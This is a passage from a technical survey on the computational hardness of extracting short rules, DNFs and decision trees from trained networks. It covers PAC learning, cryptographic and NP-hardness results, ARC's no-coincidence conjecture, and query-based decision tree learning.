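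With this change, the data always come from a single function, and the problem becomes an implicit form of MCSP in which a generator of examples replaces the truth table.

Finding the small circuit need not reveal the key to φ. All circuits that fit every example compute the same function, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) uses this idea to show that, if obfuscators exist, no NP-hardness reduction to approximate MCSP can come with a fast way to turn small circuits back into solutions of the original problem. Goldberg and colleagues extend this result to the implicit version.

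Someone who has a network starts with more information than the theorem assumes, because the network is itself a circuit that predicts every label. The patternless case therefore cannot arise unless the network is vastly larger than s. The theorem applies more directly to someone who has only a source of labelled data and wants to know whether any compact model of it exists.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

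The original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices together form a short explanation of an obfuscated circuit, even if nobody can find them. Anyone given both can rerun the obfuscator and check that its output matches the obfuscated circuit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for explanations of neural network behaviour, conjectures that every circuit with a sufficiently surprising property has a short, checkable explanation. ARC starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason.

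The formal version, in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, is about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit is one-to-one, so the whole circuit permutes its inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

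- for every C with property P, V accepts C with some π of length polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

In a random permutation, each of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them do so is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10 that is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with property P presumably has some structure that causes it.

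ARC's first attempt used circuits with one output bit and the property "always outputs 1". A checker could test for this property by trying a few random inputs, and many natural kinds of random circuit compute a constant anyway.

With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also thinks is false. To see why P is hard to confirm, take any circuit D on n bits and build a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit strings x, y and z, flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0, and otherwise changes nothing. This circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, which is coNP-complete to decide. But the checker in the conjecture can accept every circuit built this way, whether or not D ever outputs 1, because random circuits almost never have this form.

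This is also ARC's answer to the main objection in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, where a critic argued that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that most facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. ARC replied that the advice need not be a proof, only evidence of structure that could produce the property. That answers the point about long proofs, but it doesn't show that every surprising circuit has such structure, which is what the conjecture asserts.

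ARC's evidence comes from small circuits. When its researchers sampled random small circuits with property P, it was obvious from looking at the circuit why it had the property. However, the property is much less surprising at small sizes, since about one random permutation in 10,000 has it for n = 3.

Other commenters questioned the 99% figure, which ARC admitted was a convenient choice. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a further assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions.

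The conjecture dates from 2023 and remains open. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false, and that ARC has not worked on it directly for some time. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Even a proof would not guarantee readable rules, because the advice only has to be checkable by a program. ARC expects an explanation of a language model to contain a great many learned regularities, such as "Obama" usually following "Barack", and does not require it to be understandable to people.

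## Learning rules from labelled examples

Suppose a bank has retired a credit-scoring network but kept 120,000 applications, each recorded with the network's yes or no. Nobody can run the network or look at its weights any more, but an algorithm might still find a short rule in the records that matches its decisions. Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning is about when an algorithm can do this. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the work that followed.

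### Probably approximately correct

In Valiant's model, an unknown function f belongs to a known class, such as DNFs with at most ten terms. A learning algorithm receives random inputs from some fixed distribution, each labelled with f's output, and returns a hypothesis h. With probability at least 1 − δ, h must disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. Such a hypothesis is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The model allows for ε because rare inputs may never appear among the examples, and for δ because the examples may be unrepresentative by chance. The algorithm has to succeed for every f in the class and every distribution, in time polynomial in the number of variables, the size of f, 1/ε and 1/δ.

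Valiant gave such an algorithm for rules that consist of a single AND. It starts with every possible condition and deletes those that are false on some example with output 1. Here is a run with four variables, where the hidden rule is "A AND NOT C":

| Example (A, B, C, D) | Output | Conditions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | | A, NOT A, B, NOT B, C, NOT C, D, NOT D |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | A, B, NOT C, NOT D |
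| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | A, B, NOT C, NOT D |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | A, NOT C |

The conditions in the hidden rule are true whenever the output is 1, so the algorithm never deletes them. It can therefore err only by outputting 0 where f outputs 1. This happens when a superfluous condition that the algorithm has not yet deleted is false. Such a condition was true on every positive example so far, so it is unlikely to cause errors often in future.

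### Enough data, too many candidates

The number of examples needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose an algorithm always returns some rule from a set H that fits all m examples. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). H contains |H| rules, so the chance that any bad one fits everything is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

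m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In an AND over 100 variables, each variable can appear plain, negated or not at all, so there are 3^100 possible ANDs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 11,300 examples are enough. There are at most 3^1000 ten-term DNFs, and for these the bound is about 110,000, so the bank has enough records. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of |H|, that is, with the length of the rule's description. Raising confidence by lowering δ from 5% to one in a million adds only about 1,100 examples.

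But the bound assumes that someone has already found a rule that fits. Trying every ten-term DNF would mean checking about 10⁴⁷⁷ candidates. If P equalled NP, there would be a fast way to find a fitting rule in any reasonable class, so theorems about the hardness of learning must all assume at least that P ≠ NP.

For some classes, the search is easy even though the rules are very long when written as a DNF. A DNF for the parity of 100 variables needs 2^99 terms. But if f is the parity of some unknown subset of the variables, each example gives a linear equation that the subset must satisfy. By the bound, about 7,200 examples are enough, and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination.

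### A graph-colouring problem in disguise

The search is hard for DNFs with two or more terms. Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved this in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* by a reduction from a generalized form of graph colouring. For three terms, it is enough to reduce from ordinary three-colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

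A graph might have four vertices, numbered 1 to 4, and every edge except the one between 1 and 4. Each vertex becomes an example with label 1, in which only that vertex's variable is 0. Each edge becomes an example with label 0, in which only the variables of its two endpoints are 0.

| Part of the graph | x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertex 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Vertex 2 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
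| Vertex 3 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 |
| Vertex 4 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 |
| Edge 1–2 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 |
| Edge 1–3 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 |
| Edge 2–3 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| Edge 2–4 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 |
| Edge 3–4 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 |

One valid colouring makes vertices 1 and 4 red, 2 green and 3 blue. To turn it into a DNF, write one term for each colour, containing the variables of all the vertices that do not have that colour:

(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄)

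This fits all nine examples. A vertex's example sets a single variable to 0, and the term for that vertex's colour leaves that variable out. An edge's example sets the variables for its two endpoints to 0. The endpoints have different colours, so every term contains at least one of those variables.

Conversely, any three-term DNF that fits the examples gives a colouring. Each vertex's example makes some term true, and that term can serve as the vertex's colour. Suppose two neighbours, i and j, got the same term. The term is true when only xᵢ is 0 and also when only xⱼ is 0, so it can't contain either variable, with or without a NOT. It is therefore also true when both are 0. That input is the example for the edge between i and j, which has label 0, so the DNF would not fit the examples.

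If the graph also had an edge between vertices 1 and 4, the example 0110 would have label 0. All four vertices would then be neighbours of each other and need four colours, so no three-term DNF would fit the examples.

A fast learning algorithm for three-term DNFs could therefore solve the colouring problem. The algorithm would receive random draws from the nine examples, all equally likely, with ε set to 0.1. A single mistake would give an error of 1/9, which exceeds ε, so a successful answer must fit all nine. If the graph has no colouring, no three-term DNF fits them all, and checking the algorithm's output against the table will reveal a mistake. Because the procedure uses randomness, it shows that three-term DNFs have no fast learning algorithm unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems with a fast randomized method that never wrongly answers "yes". Most researchers believe NP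 and RP are different. The proof uses a peculiar distribution, and Pitt and Valiant point out that learning may still be feasible for natural distributions.

### The same function in another form

The colouring examples also have a fitting rule that anyone can write down at once:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₄) AND (x₃ OR x₄)

This formula lists the edges. It fits the examples because a vertex's example contains a single 0, which can't make an OR of two variables false, while an edge's example makes that edge's OR false. The same method works for every graph, including those with no three-colouring. For this graph, the formula computes the same function as the three-term DNF.

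A 3-CNF is an AND of ORs, each with at most three conditions. Every three-term DNF has an equivalent 3-CNF, which contains an OR for every way of picking one condition from each term. Valiant's algorithm can learn this 3-CNF by treating each possible OR as a single condition. It starts with all the possible ORs, about 1.3 million for 100 variables, and deletes any that are false on a positive example.

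Theorists call learning proper if the answer must have a prescribed form, usually that of the unknown function, and improper if any form will do. Three-term DNFs are hard to learn properly but easy to learn improperly, so the difficulty comes from requiring three if-then rules, not from predicting the function. Pitt and Valiant, who credit the observation to Ravi Boppana, compare it to the familiar advice to try a richer representation when stuck on a problem.

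The richer representation requires more examples. By the sample-size bound, about 33,000 examples are enough to learn a three-term DNF over 100 variables with the same ε and δ, but the 3-CNF method needs about 91 million for the same guarantee. Its answer may also contain many thousands of ORs, too many to be useful to a reader. With ten terms, the ORs have up to ten conditions, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible ORs. The running time grows like n^O(k) for k terms, and Servedio reports that nobody has improved on this for fixed k in four decades.

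Pitt and Valiant consider points-based rules such as "it is an elephant if it has at least 5 of these 12 features", where the algorithm must find both the list of features and the cut-off. Properly learning these rules is also impossible in polynomial time unless NP = RP. Allowing unequal weights makes the rules harder for people to use but easier to learn, because each example becomes a linear inequality in the weights and linear programming finds a solution quickly.

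### Allowing a longer list

An investigator could settle for more rules than the minimum. The colouring reduction alone doesn't rule this out, because a DNF with one term per vertex always fits the examples. Pitt and Valiant showed only that, for k ≥ 4, learning k-term DNFs remains hard even if the answer may have up to 2k − 3 terms.

*The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* (Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues, 2007) removed the restriction on the output's length. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNFs by producing DNFs, even if its answer may be longer than the shortest one by any polynomial factor. The proof combines copies of a graph into a graph product, which widens the gap between graphs that need few colours and graphs that need many, until even a long DNF would distinguish them. The theorem still holds if each rule in the list may be a threshold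 gate instead of an AND.

There is also a proper algorithm for DNFs with s terms that runs in time n^O(√(n log s)). The fastest known improper algorithm has an exponent closer to the cube root of n. It uses linear programming to find a polynomial of fairly low degree whose sign matches the labels in the data, and a theorem guarantees that every DNF has such a polynomial. So nobody knows a fast method for learning long DNFs, even when the answer can take any form.

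### Learning as codebreaking

If a function is hard to learn in every form, no fast algorithm can predict its outputs. NP-hardness proofs like the one from colouring don't establish hardness this strong, and the first arguments that did came from cryptography. For example, a fast learner for small circuits would break pseudorandom functions. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended this kind of hardness to much simpler functions by treating an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm.

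In public-key encryption, everybody can encrypt but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt. A toy version of the RSA scheme encrypts a message x as the remainder of x³ on division by 55. An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages and record the last bit of each:

| Message | Encrypted message (input) | Last bit of message (label) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 |
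| 7 | 13 | 1 |

These are labelled examples of decryption. For RSA with large numbers, a theorem from 1988 shows that anyone who can predict the last bit slightly better than by guessing can recover whole messages. A fast learner would therefore break the scheme. Yet a short rule exists, and the owner of the key has it: raise the input to the power 27, divide by 55, and take the last bit of the remainder. (The number 27 comes from the factors 5 and 11 of 55, and for large numbers no one knows a fast way to find the factors.)

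Raising a number to a large power seems to need a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by having each input list the remainders of y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, where y is the encrypted message. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the rule only has to multiply four numbers from the list. For y = 8, those numbers are 8, 9, 16 and 36, and their product leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. The eavesdropper can compute the powers too, so the longer input makes learning no easier.

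Formulas of polynomial size can multiply a list of numbers, and so can networks of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers. If RSA is secure, no fast algorithm can therefore learn either class, even if it only has to predict slightly better than guessing and can use any form of hypothesis that a computer can evaluate quickly. A large quantum computer would break RSA, but Servedio describes a similar theorem based on newer lattice-based encryption. This theorem covers ANDs of threshold gates, which are networks with a single hidden layer.

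### What the hardness of DNFs rests on

Polynomial-size DNFs seem too simple to perform decryption, so the evidence that they are hard to learn rests on other assumptions. In *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) use a hardness assumption about random K-SAT. They argue that P ≠ NP alone is unlikely to be enough without a dramatic breakthrough. The NP-hardness theorem of Goldberg and colleagues, for example, also needs obfuscation and an assumption about proof systems.

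A K-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of K conditions. A random formula with far more clauses than variables almost certainly has no assignment that makes every clause true. A refutation algorithm has to recognize most such formulas as unsatisfiable without ever rejecting a satisfiable one. More clauses make the task easier. The assumption is that, for every exponent d, there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas with n variables and n^d clauses.

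A formula can be turned into a learning problem by cutting its clauses into blocks of t, each labelled 1, and adding blocks of freshly drawn random clauses, each labelled 0. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the rule "this assignment satisfies every clause in the block" labels all the original blocks and nearly all the new ones correctly. With three conditions per clause and t = 100, a given assignment satisfies a whole random block with probability (7/8)^100, less than two in a million. But if the formula was itself random, the two kinds of block look alike and no rule can predict the labels. A fast learner could therefore be used to tell the two cases apart, by testing the rule it produces on blocks left out of training.

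The rule in this argument is an AND of t ORs, and swapping the labels turns it into a DNF with t terms. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) describes a reduction with these dimensions, where each example is 2nt bits long. Because t must grow slightly faster than log n, the theorem applies to DNFs with slightly more than log n terms.

The evidence for the assumption is decades of failed attempts to refute such formulas with few clauses. The algorithms that Daniely and Vardi (2020) cite in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* need on the order of n^⌈K/2⌉ clauses when K is at least 4.

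Still, assumptions of this type have failed before. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), Daniely recounts that the first work in this line relied on a more speculative assumption about general constraint problems, and that other researchers refuted this assumption about a year later. The assumption that replaced it, about random K-SAT, was better studied.

*On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper result based on two further assumptions. The first is that local pseudorandom generators exist. These stretch a random seed into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed. Such a generator becomes a learning problem if each example lists the k positions that an output bit depends on and is labelled with that bit. The hidden rule contains the seed. Because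 k bits have only 2^k possible combinations of values, a DNF can express the rule in at most 2^k terms, with a suitable encoding of the positions. The second assumption concerns noisy linear equations, each of which gives the parity of a few unknown bits, with some of the answers wrong. Elimination would find the bits quickly if there were no errors, but with them the problem appears to be hard.

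Under either assumption, DNFs are hard to learn, whatever form the learner's output takes, if the number of terms (rules) grows with the number of variables, however slowly. For a fixed number of terms, the method based on ANDs of ORs runs in polynomial time.

### Rules about text

Programmers write patterns for text as regular expressions, which combine symbols by sequence, alternatives and repetition. Attias and colleagues became interested in them because of research on which such patterns transformers can represent and learn. They translate any DNF into a regular expression that reads the variables in order. For example, (x₁ AND NOT x₃ AND x₄) OR (NOT x₂ AND x₃) becomes

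1(0|1)01 | (0|1)01(0|1)

where the bar means "or". The first alternative requires a 1, then anything, then 0 and 1. Because the expression is at most about as long as the number of terms times the number of variables, the hardness of DNFs carries over under any of the three assumptions. Adding irrelevant symbols to the text strengthens the theorem further: for every constant c > 0, regular expressions of size n^c are hard to learn from texts of length n, so the pattern may be far shorter than the text.

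Under the local-generator assumption, regular expressions are hard to learn even if all texts are equally likely. No such theorem is known for DNFs. When all inputs are equally likely, long terms are almost never true, so a learner can ignore them and search only the short ones. For DNFs of polynomial size at a fixed error rate, this takes time n^O(log n), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

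### When even the best short rule makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. A short rule for a network will usually be wrong on some inputs, so the realistic aim is to find one nearly as accurate as the best short rule available. Servedio calls this agnostic learning, and it is much harder. Valiant's algorithm fails at it. If the four-variable example had included the input 0, 1, 1, 0 with output 1, the algorithm would have deleted both A and NOT C, the only two conditions that mattered.

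Servedio reports that even when some AND agrees with the labels on 99% of the examples, finding an AND or any other single threshold gate that is right on 51% is NP-hard in the worst case. Allowing other forms of answer may not help. An efficient agnostic learner for ANDs would also learn DNFs, because in any DNF with s terms, some term covers at least a 1/s share of the positive inputs and none of the negative ones. That term predicts the labels somewhat better than guessing, and a standard technique called boosting can combine many such rules into an accurate one.

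### Examples that include the working

A label normally contains only the final answer, but Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, study what happens when the examples also show the steps. Their model is a single threshold gate that reads a string of bits, appends its output to the string, and repeats. The last bit is the answer. Under cryptographic assumptions, nobody can learn this function efficiently from inputs and final answers alone, even though a polynomial number of examples contains enough information. When the intermediate bits are visible, each step is a separate example of the same gate, and suitable weights are easy to find.

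The advantage can disappear if the steps come from two sources. In one of their theorems, two gates with different weights always give the same answers, and each supplies the steps for a different subset of the inputs. Learning is then hard again, even though every example is marked with its source. The learner can imitate either gate on that gate's own inputs, but may have no efficient way to tell which to imitate on a new input.

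### When the network still exists

The cryptographic theorems are no obstacle to explaining a network that has already been trained. They rule out finding any accurate and fast predictor, and a trained network is already such a predictor. Kearns and Valiant remark that once an algorithm has such a hypothesis, the learning problem is essentially solved and the form of the hypothesis is of secondary concern, but in rule extraction the form is the main concern.

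These theorems limit which networks efficient training can produce. If RSA is secure, no efficient training method will turn examples of encrypted messages into a network that decrypts them, although an engineer with the secret key could build one by hand.

A working network also removes the shortage of labelled data. The bank could never collect the 91 million past decisions that the 3-CNF method needs, but a network can label that many applications if someone can supply realistic ones. The investigator can also choose which inputs the network labels, which makes some classes of rules much easier to learn.

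Proper learning remains hard even with full access to the network. The list of edges from the colouring problem translates directly into a network of six threshold gates, one for each OR and one for the AND. Anyone can build the corresponding network for a larger graph without knowing whether the graph has a three-colouring. The builder knows every weight, understands every gate and can label any number of inputs. But a fast method for finding three if-then rules that match such networks on the vertex and edge inputs, whenever such rules exist, would solve an NP-complete problem.

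## Extracting a decision tree by querying a model

*The Complexity of Learning Decision Trees* (Koch, 2025) models turning a trained network into a decision tree as PAC learning with queries. The network computes a function f, and the algorithm can query f on any input. It also receives random inputs from a distribution D, which represents the cases that matter in practice. It must return a tree that is ε-close to f under D and not much larger than necessary.

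The hardness theorems for this task assume that some tree with s leaves computes f exactly. This is not guaranteed for real networks, but the assumption makes the theorems stronger, because they show that the search is hard even when a small tree exists.

### Why queries spoil the older proofs

Proofs that trees are hard to learn from random examples start from Set Cover, the NP-complete problem of covering a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Each set gets a variable, and each item becomes an example in which only the variables for the sets containing that item are 1, with output 1. The all-zero input is an example with output 0. The hidden function is the OR of the variables in a smallest cover. Any OR that fits the examples also gives a cover, because it must output 1 on every item's example. An algorithm that finds a short OR therefore solves Set Cover.

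With queries, the algorithm could set one variable at a time to 1 and identify the hidden cover from the outputs. The reduction must also answer those queries, which requires knowing a smallest cover, the very thing the original problem asks for.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, avoided this with a function that is easy to compute from a graph, but whose smallest tree has a size that depends on an NP-hard property of the graph. They proved that, for some constant ε, no polynomial-time algorithm with queries can always find an ε-close tree with s leaves, unless NP = RP. The question had been open since at least 1993. Their *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (2024) extended the result to trees with up to C·s leaves, for any constant C, with the permitted error ε depending on C.

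White-box access does not help. The 2023 proof still works if the algorithm receives full descriptions of f and D.

### The edge function of a graph

A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The edge-indicator function of a graph has one input bit per vertex. It outputs 1 when exactly two bits are 1 and an edge joins their vertices.

Two graphs with three edges each show how covers affect trees. In the star, vertex 1 is joined to vertices 2, 3 and 4, so vertex 1 alone is a cover. In the triangle, vertices 1, 2 and 3 are all joined to each other, so a cover needs two of them.

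The inputs that matter most are those that mark an edge, where the output is 1, and those in which one of the edge's two bits has been switched off, where the output is 0. Small trees handle these inputs:

- Star: test x₁. If it is 0, output 0. Otherwise test x₂, x₃ and x₄ in turn, and output 1 as soon as one of them is 1. This tree has five leaves.
- Triangle: test x₁. If it is 1, test x₂ and x₃ in the same way. If it is 0, only the edge between 2 and 3 is left, so test x₂ and, if that is 1, x₃. This tree has six leaves.

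No smaller tree works. If the path a tree follows when every answer is 0 tested neither end of some edge, that edge's input would reach the same leaf as the input with one end switched off, and one of the two outputs would be wrong. So the vertices tested on the path form a cover. Each edge's input leaves the path at the first of its ends to be tested, and the tree must then test the other end too. For a graph with m edges and a smallest cover of size k, the tree therefore needs at least k + m tests. Since a tree has one more leaf than it has tests, it needs at least k + m + 1 leaves.

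The full function also requires checking that no other bits are 1. With these checks, the star's tree has eight leaves and the triangle's only seven, even though the star has the smaller vertex cover. Koch and colleagues therefore give each vertex ℓ extra copies of its bit. The new function outputs 1 if the original bits mark an edge and all the copies for its two ends are also 1. Nearly every test now becomes ℓ + 1 tests, but the number of checks for stray bits doesn't grow, because they involve only the original bits.

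| | Star | Triangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest vertex cover | 1 | 2 |
| Leaves needed for the inputs that matter most | 5 | 6 |
| Leaves needed for the full function | 8 | 7 |
| Leaves needed with 99 copies | at most 404 | at least 501 |

For some constants δ > 0 and d, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a vertex cover of size k from graphs that need at least (1 + δ)k vertices, even if no vertex has more than d edges. Each vertex then covers at most d edges, so k must be at least m/d, where m is the number of edges. Without this limit, m could be so much larger than k that the difference in cover size would hardly affect the size of the tree.

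### Trees that make mistakes

The algorithm may return a tree with some errors, so the lower bound has to allow for them. The 2024 proof does this by showing that a tree with few errors is easy to repair.

With 99 copies, the input for each edge contains 200 ones. The hard distribution picks an edge at random. Half the time it produces that edge's input unchanged, and half the time it changes a random one of the 200 ones to 0. Suppose the tree leaves j of the 200 ones untested on the path that the edge's input follows. Then j of the altered inputs reach the same leaf and get the same answer, although their correct answer is different. The tree is wrong either on the edge's input or on all j altered ones, so its error rate for that edge is at least j/400, which is the hard-distribution lemma for the edge function.

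The patch-up lemma repairs the tree by adding tests for the j missing ones at the leaf that each edge's input reaches. Each new test adds one leaf, and the patched tree is correct on every input in the distribution.

For the triangle, if the error rate is 1%, j is at most 4 on average, or 12 in total over the three edges. The patched tree needs at least 501 leaves, so the original had at least 489, while the star has an exact tree with 404 leaves. In general, a tree with error ε has at least (ℓ + 1)(k + (1 − 4ε)m) leaves.

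The reduction runs the supposed learning algorithm on a graph's edge function and answers the algorithm's queries from the graph. It then counts the leaves of the resulting tree and computes the tree's error exactly, which is quick because few inputs have nonzero probability under the distribution. If the tree is small and accurate, the graph has a small cover.

### Multiplying the gap

This proves hardness only for trees slightly above the minimum size. To widen the gap, the 2024 proof uses the parity of r copies of the edge function, each with its own input. A tree can compute this by handling the inputs one after another, with a copy of the next tree at every leaf of the previous one, so the sizes multiply. Savický proved in 2002 that no exact tree is smaller. For r = 10, the ratio of 501 to 404 grows from 1.24 to 8.6.

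Trees with errors need a more precise theorem than was available. An earlier result by Drucker gave a lower bound of the form S^(cr) for some c < 1, where S is the size needed for one copy. Even c = 0.95 would lose the whole gap in this example, because 501^9.5 is smaller than 404^10. Koch and colleagues generalized the patch-up and hard-distribution lemmas to parities and obtained the lower bound

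[(ℓ + 1)(k + m)]^r − ε · [8m(ℓ + 1)]^r

The second term limits how large the error ε can be. For ten triangles with 99 copies, the bound is positive only if ε is below about 1.5 in ten million. For any fixed C, the permitted error is a constant, but it shrinks exponentially as r grows. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast method for finding trees that are 99% faithful and at most 100 times larger than necessary.

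If r grows with the size of the graph, the factor C can grow too, up to 2^((log s)^γ) for any γ < 1. This version assumes that satisfiability has no randomized algorithm running in quasipolynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n.

### What algorithms achieve

The main algorithms with guarantees differ in the distributions they allow and in how large their trees can get.

| Method | Distribution | Access | Time | Leaves |
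| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic programming | any | examples | 2^O(n) | s |
| Finding the relevant variables first | any | queries and examples | about 2^s | s |
| Backtracking (1989) | any | examples | n^O(log s) | n^O(log s) |
| Greedy splitting (2020) | uniform | queries | poly(n) · s^O(log s) | s^O(log s) |
| Search among influential variables (2021) | uniform | queries | poly(n) · s^O(log log s) | s |

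The last two rows give the time for a fixed error rate.

The second method appears in *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021). A tree with s leaves tests fewer than s of the n input variables. Given two inputs with different outputs, an algorithm can find a relevant variable with about log n queries by repeatedly halving the set of bits where the inputs differ. After O(s log n) queries, it can ignore the variables it has not found and search exhaustively for a tree on the rest. For numerical inputs, *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) shows that 2^O(k) · (d + log n) queries are enough to recover the labels that a k-leaf tree gives to n known points in d dimensions.

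So the obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of information, and the running time is exponential in the size of the tree, not in the number of input bits. For a tree with s = 32 leaves, 2^s is about four billion, which a computer can manage. The trees in the hardness proof are far larger than anyone would read, so the theorem wouldn't rule out finding a 32-leaf tree if a network computed one. The practical difficulty is that a network rarely matches such a tree exactly.

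Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 backtracking method avoids the exponential running time but returns larger trees. At any branching point in a tree with s leaves, one side has at most half of the leaves below that point, so a path can turn towards the smaller side at most log₂ s times. The algorithm searches for trees that meet this limit. It tries each variable at the root, looks for a simpler tree on one side, and keeps that variable once it finds one. For a target with 32 leaves the limit is five turns, but with 100 variables, a tree that meets this limit can have about 79 million leaves.

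Ehrenfeucht and Haussler asked for an algorithm that returns smaller trees, and nobody has found one that works for every distribution in comparable time. In the 2023 paper, Koch and colleagues conjecture that even with queries, no algorithm finds an accurate tree of any size in time n^o(log s). The 2024 theorem is much weaker than this conjecture because it leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could return trees with, say, s² leaves.

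Learning is easier when the output need not be a decision tree. Bshouty showed in 1993 that an algorithm can use queries to learn any decision tree in polynomial time, under any distribution, if it outputs a formula with three layers of gates. The hardness comes from requiring a tree close to the smallest size.

### When all inputs are equally likely

The edge function is hard only because the distribution concentrates on a few special inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the triangle's function with 99 copies outputs 1 on fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ inputs, so a one-leaf tree that always outputs 0 is almost perfect.

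When inputs are drawn uniformly at random, algorithms use the influence of a variable, which is the probability that redrawing its value at random changes the output. Influence is easy to estimate with queries, by running the function on random inputs before and after flipping that variable. A greedy algorithm puts the most influential variable at the root, then does the same in each subtree. However, for some functions that a tree with s leaves can compute, the greedy tree needs about s^(log s) leaves to do any better than guessing.

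Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) use a wider search in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*. They prove that any tree can be pruned until every remaining test has influence at least τ on the inputs that reach it. Pruning replaces a test with influence below τ with one of its two branches, which changes the output on at most a fraction τ of the inputs that reach the test. A random input passes through at most log₂ s tests on average, so the total error is at most τ log₂ s.

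The influences of all variables in an s-leaf tree add up to at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)/τ variables can reach the threshold. For 32 leaves and 10% error, this leaves at most 250 candidates for each test, however many input bits there are. The algorithm tries them all and keeps the best tree. It runs in almost polynomial time, n^O(log log n), when s is polynomial in n and the error isn't too small.

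The algorithm also works when f isn't a small tree, which is an advantage for networks. If the best tree with s leaves disagrees with the network on 8% of inputs, the algorithm finds one that disagrees on at most 8% + ε. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's analysis assumes that a small tree matches f exactly.

No fully polynomial algorithm is known, even if it may return trees of any size. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Open Problem*, explain why random examples alone are unlikely to be enough. Any function of log₂ n variables has a tree with n leaves, so a fully polynomial algorithm that used only random examples would also solve the long-standing problem of finding log₂ n relevant variables from such examples.

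Real inputs are rarely uniform. Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, extend the analysis of greedy splitting to distributions where the bits are independent but each has its own probability of being 1. But for a full tree with 32 leaves and 10% error, their bound on the greedy tree is about 7 × 10³⁵ leaves. The bound describes how tree size grows and does little to explain why greedy methods work well in practice. Independence is also a strong assumption for data such as loan applications, where income and debt are related.

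*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives an algorithm that first tests whether the inputs look uniform enough for its guarantee to hold, and returns a tree only if they do. The test raises the running time to (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)).

### DNFs with queries

Queries make some lists of rules easy to find, such as a DNF that contains no NOT. An algorithm can take an input with output 1 and change ones to zeros for as long as the output stays 1. The variables still set to 1 form a term of the DNF, and repeating this with other inputs finds the other terms.

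Feldman (2005) proved in *Hardness of Approximate Two-level Logic Minimization and PAC Learning with Membership Queries* that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm with queries can always return an accurate DNF for a general DNF, even if the returned DNF can be any length. This was the first NP-hardness result for PAC learning with queries of any kind. The result also covers lists in which each rule is a threshold gate.

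Feldman started from the graph-colouring reduction of Alekhnovich and colleagues, which had the same problem with queries as Set Cover. In the four-vertex colouring example from the previous section, the DNF has one term per colour, so if only x₁ and x₄ are 0, the output depends on whether vertices 1 and 4 have the same colour. No edge joins these vertices, so in a larger graph, answering such a query would require knowing the colouring.

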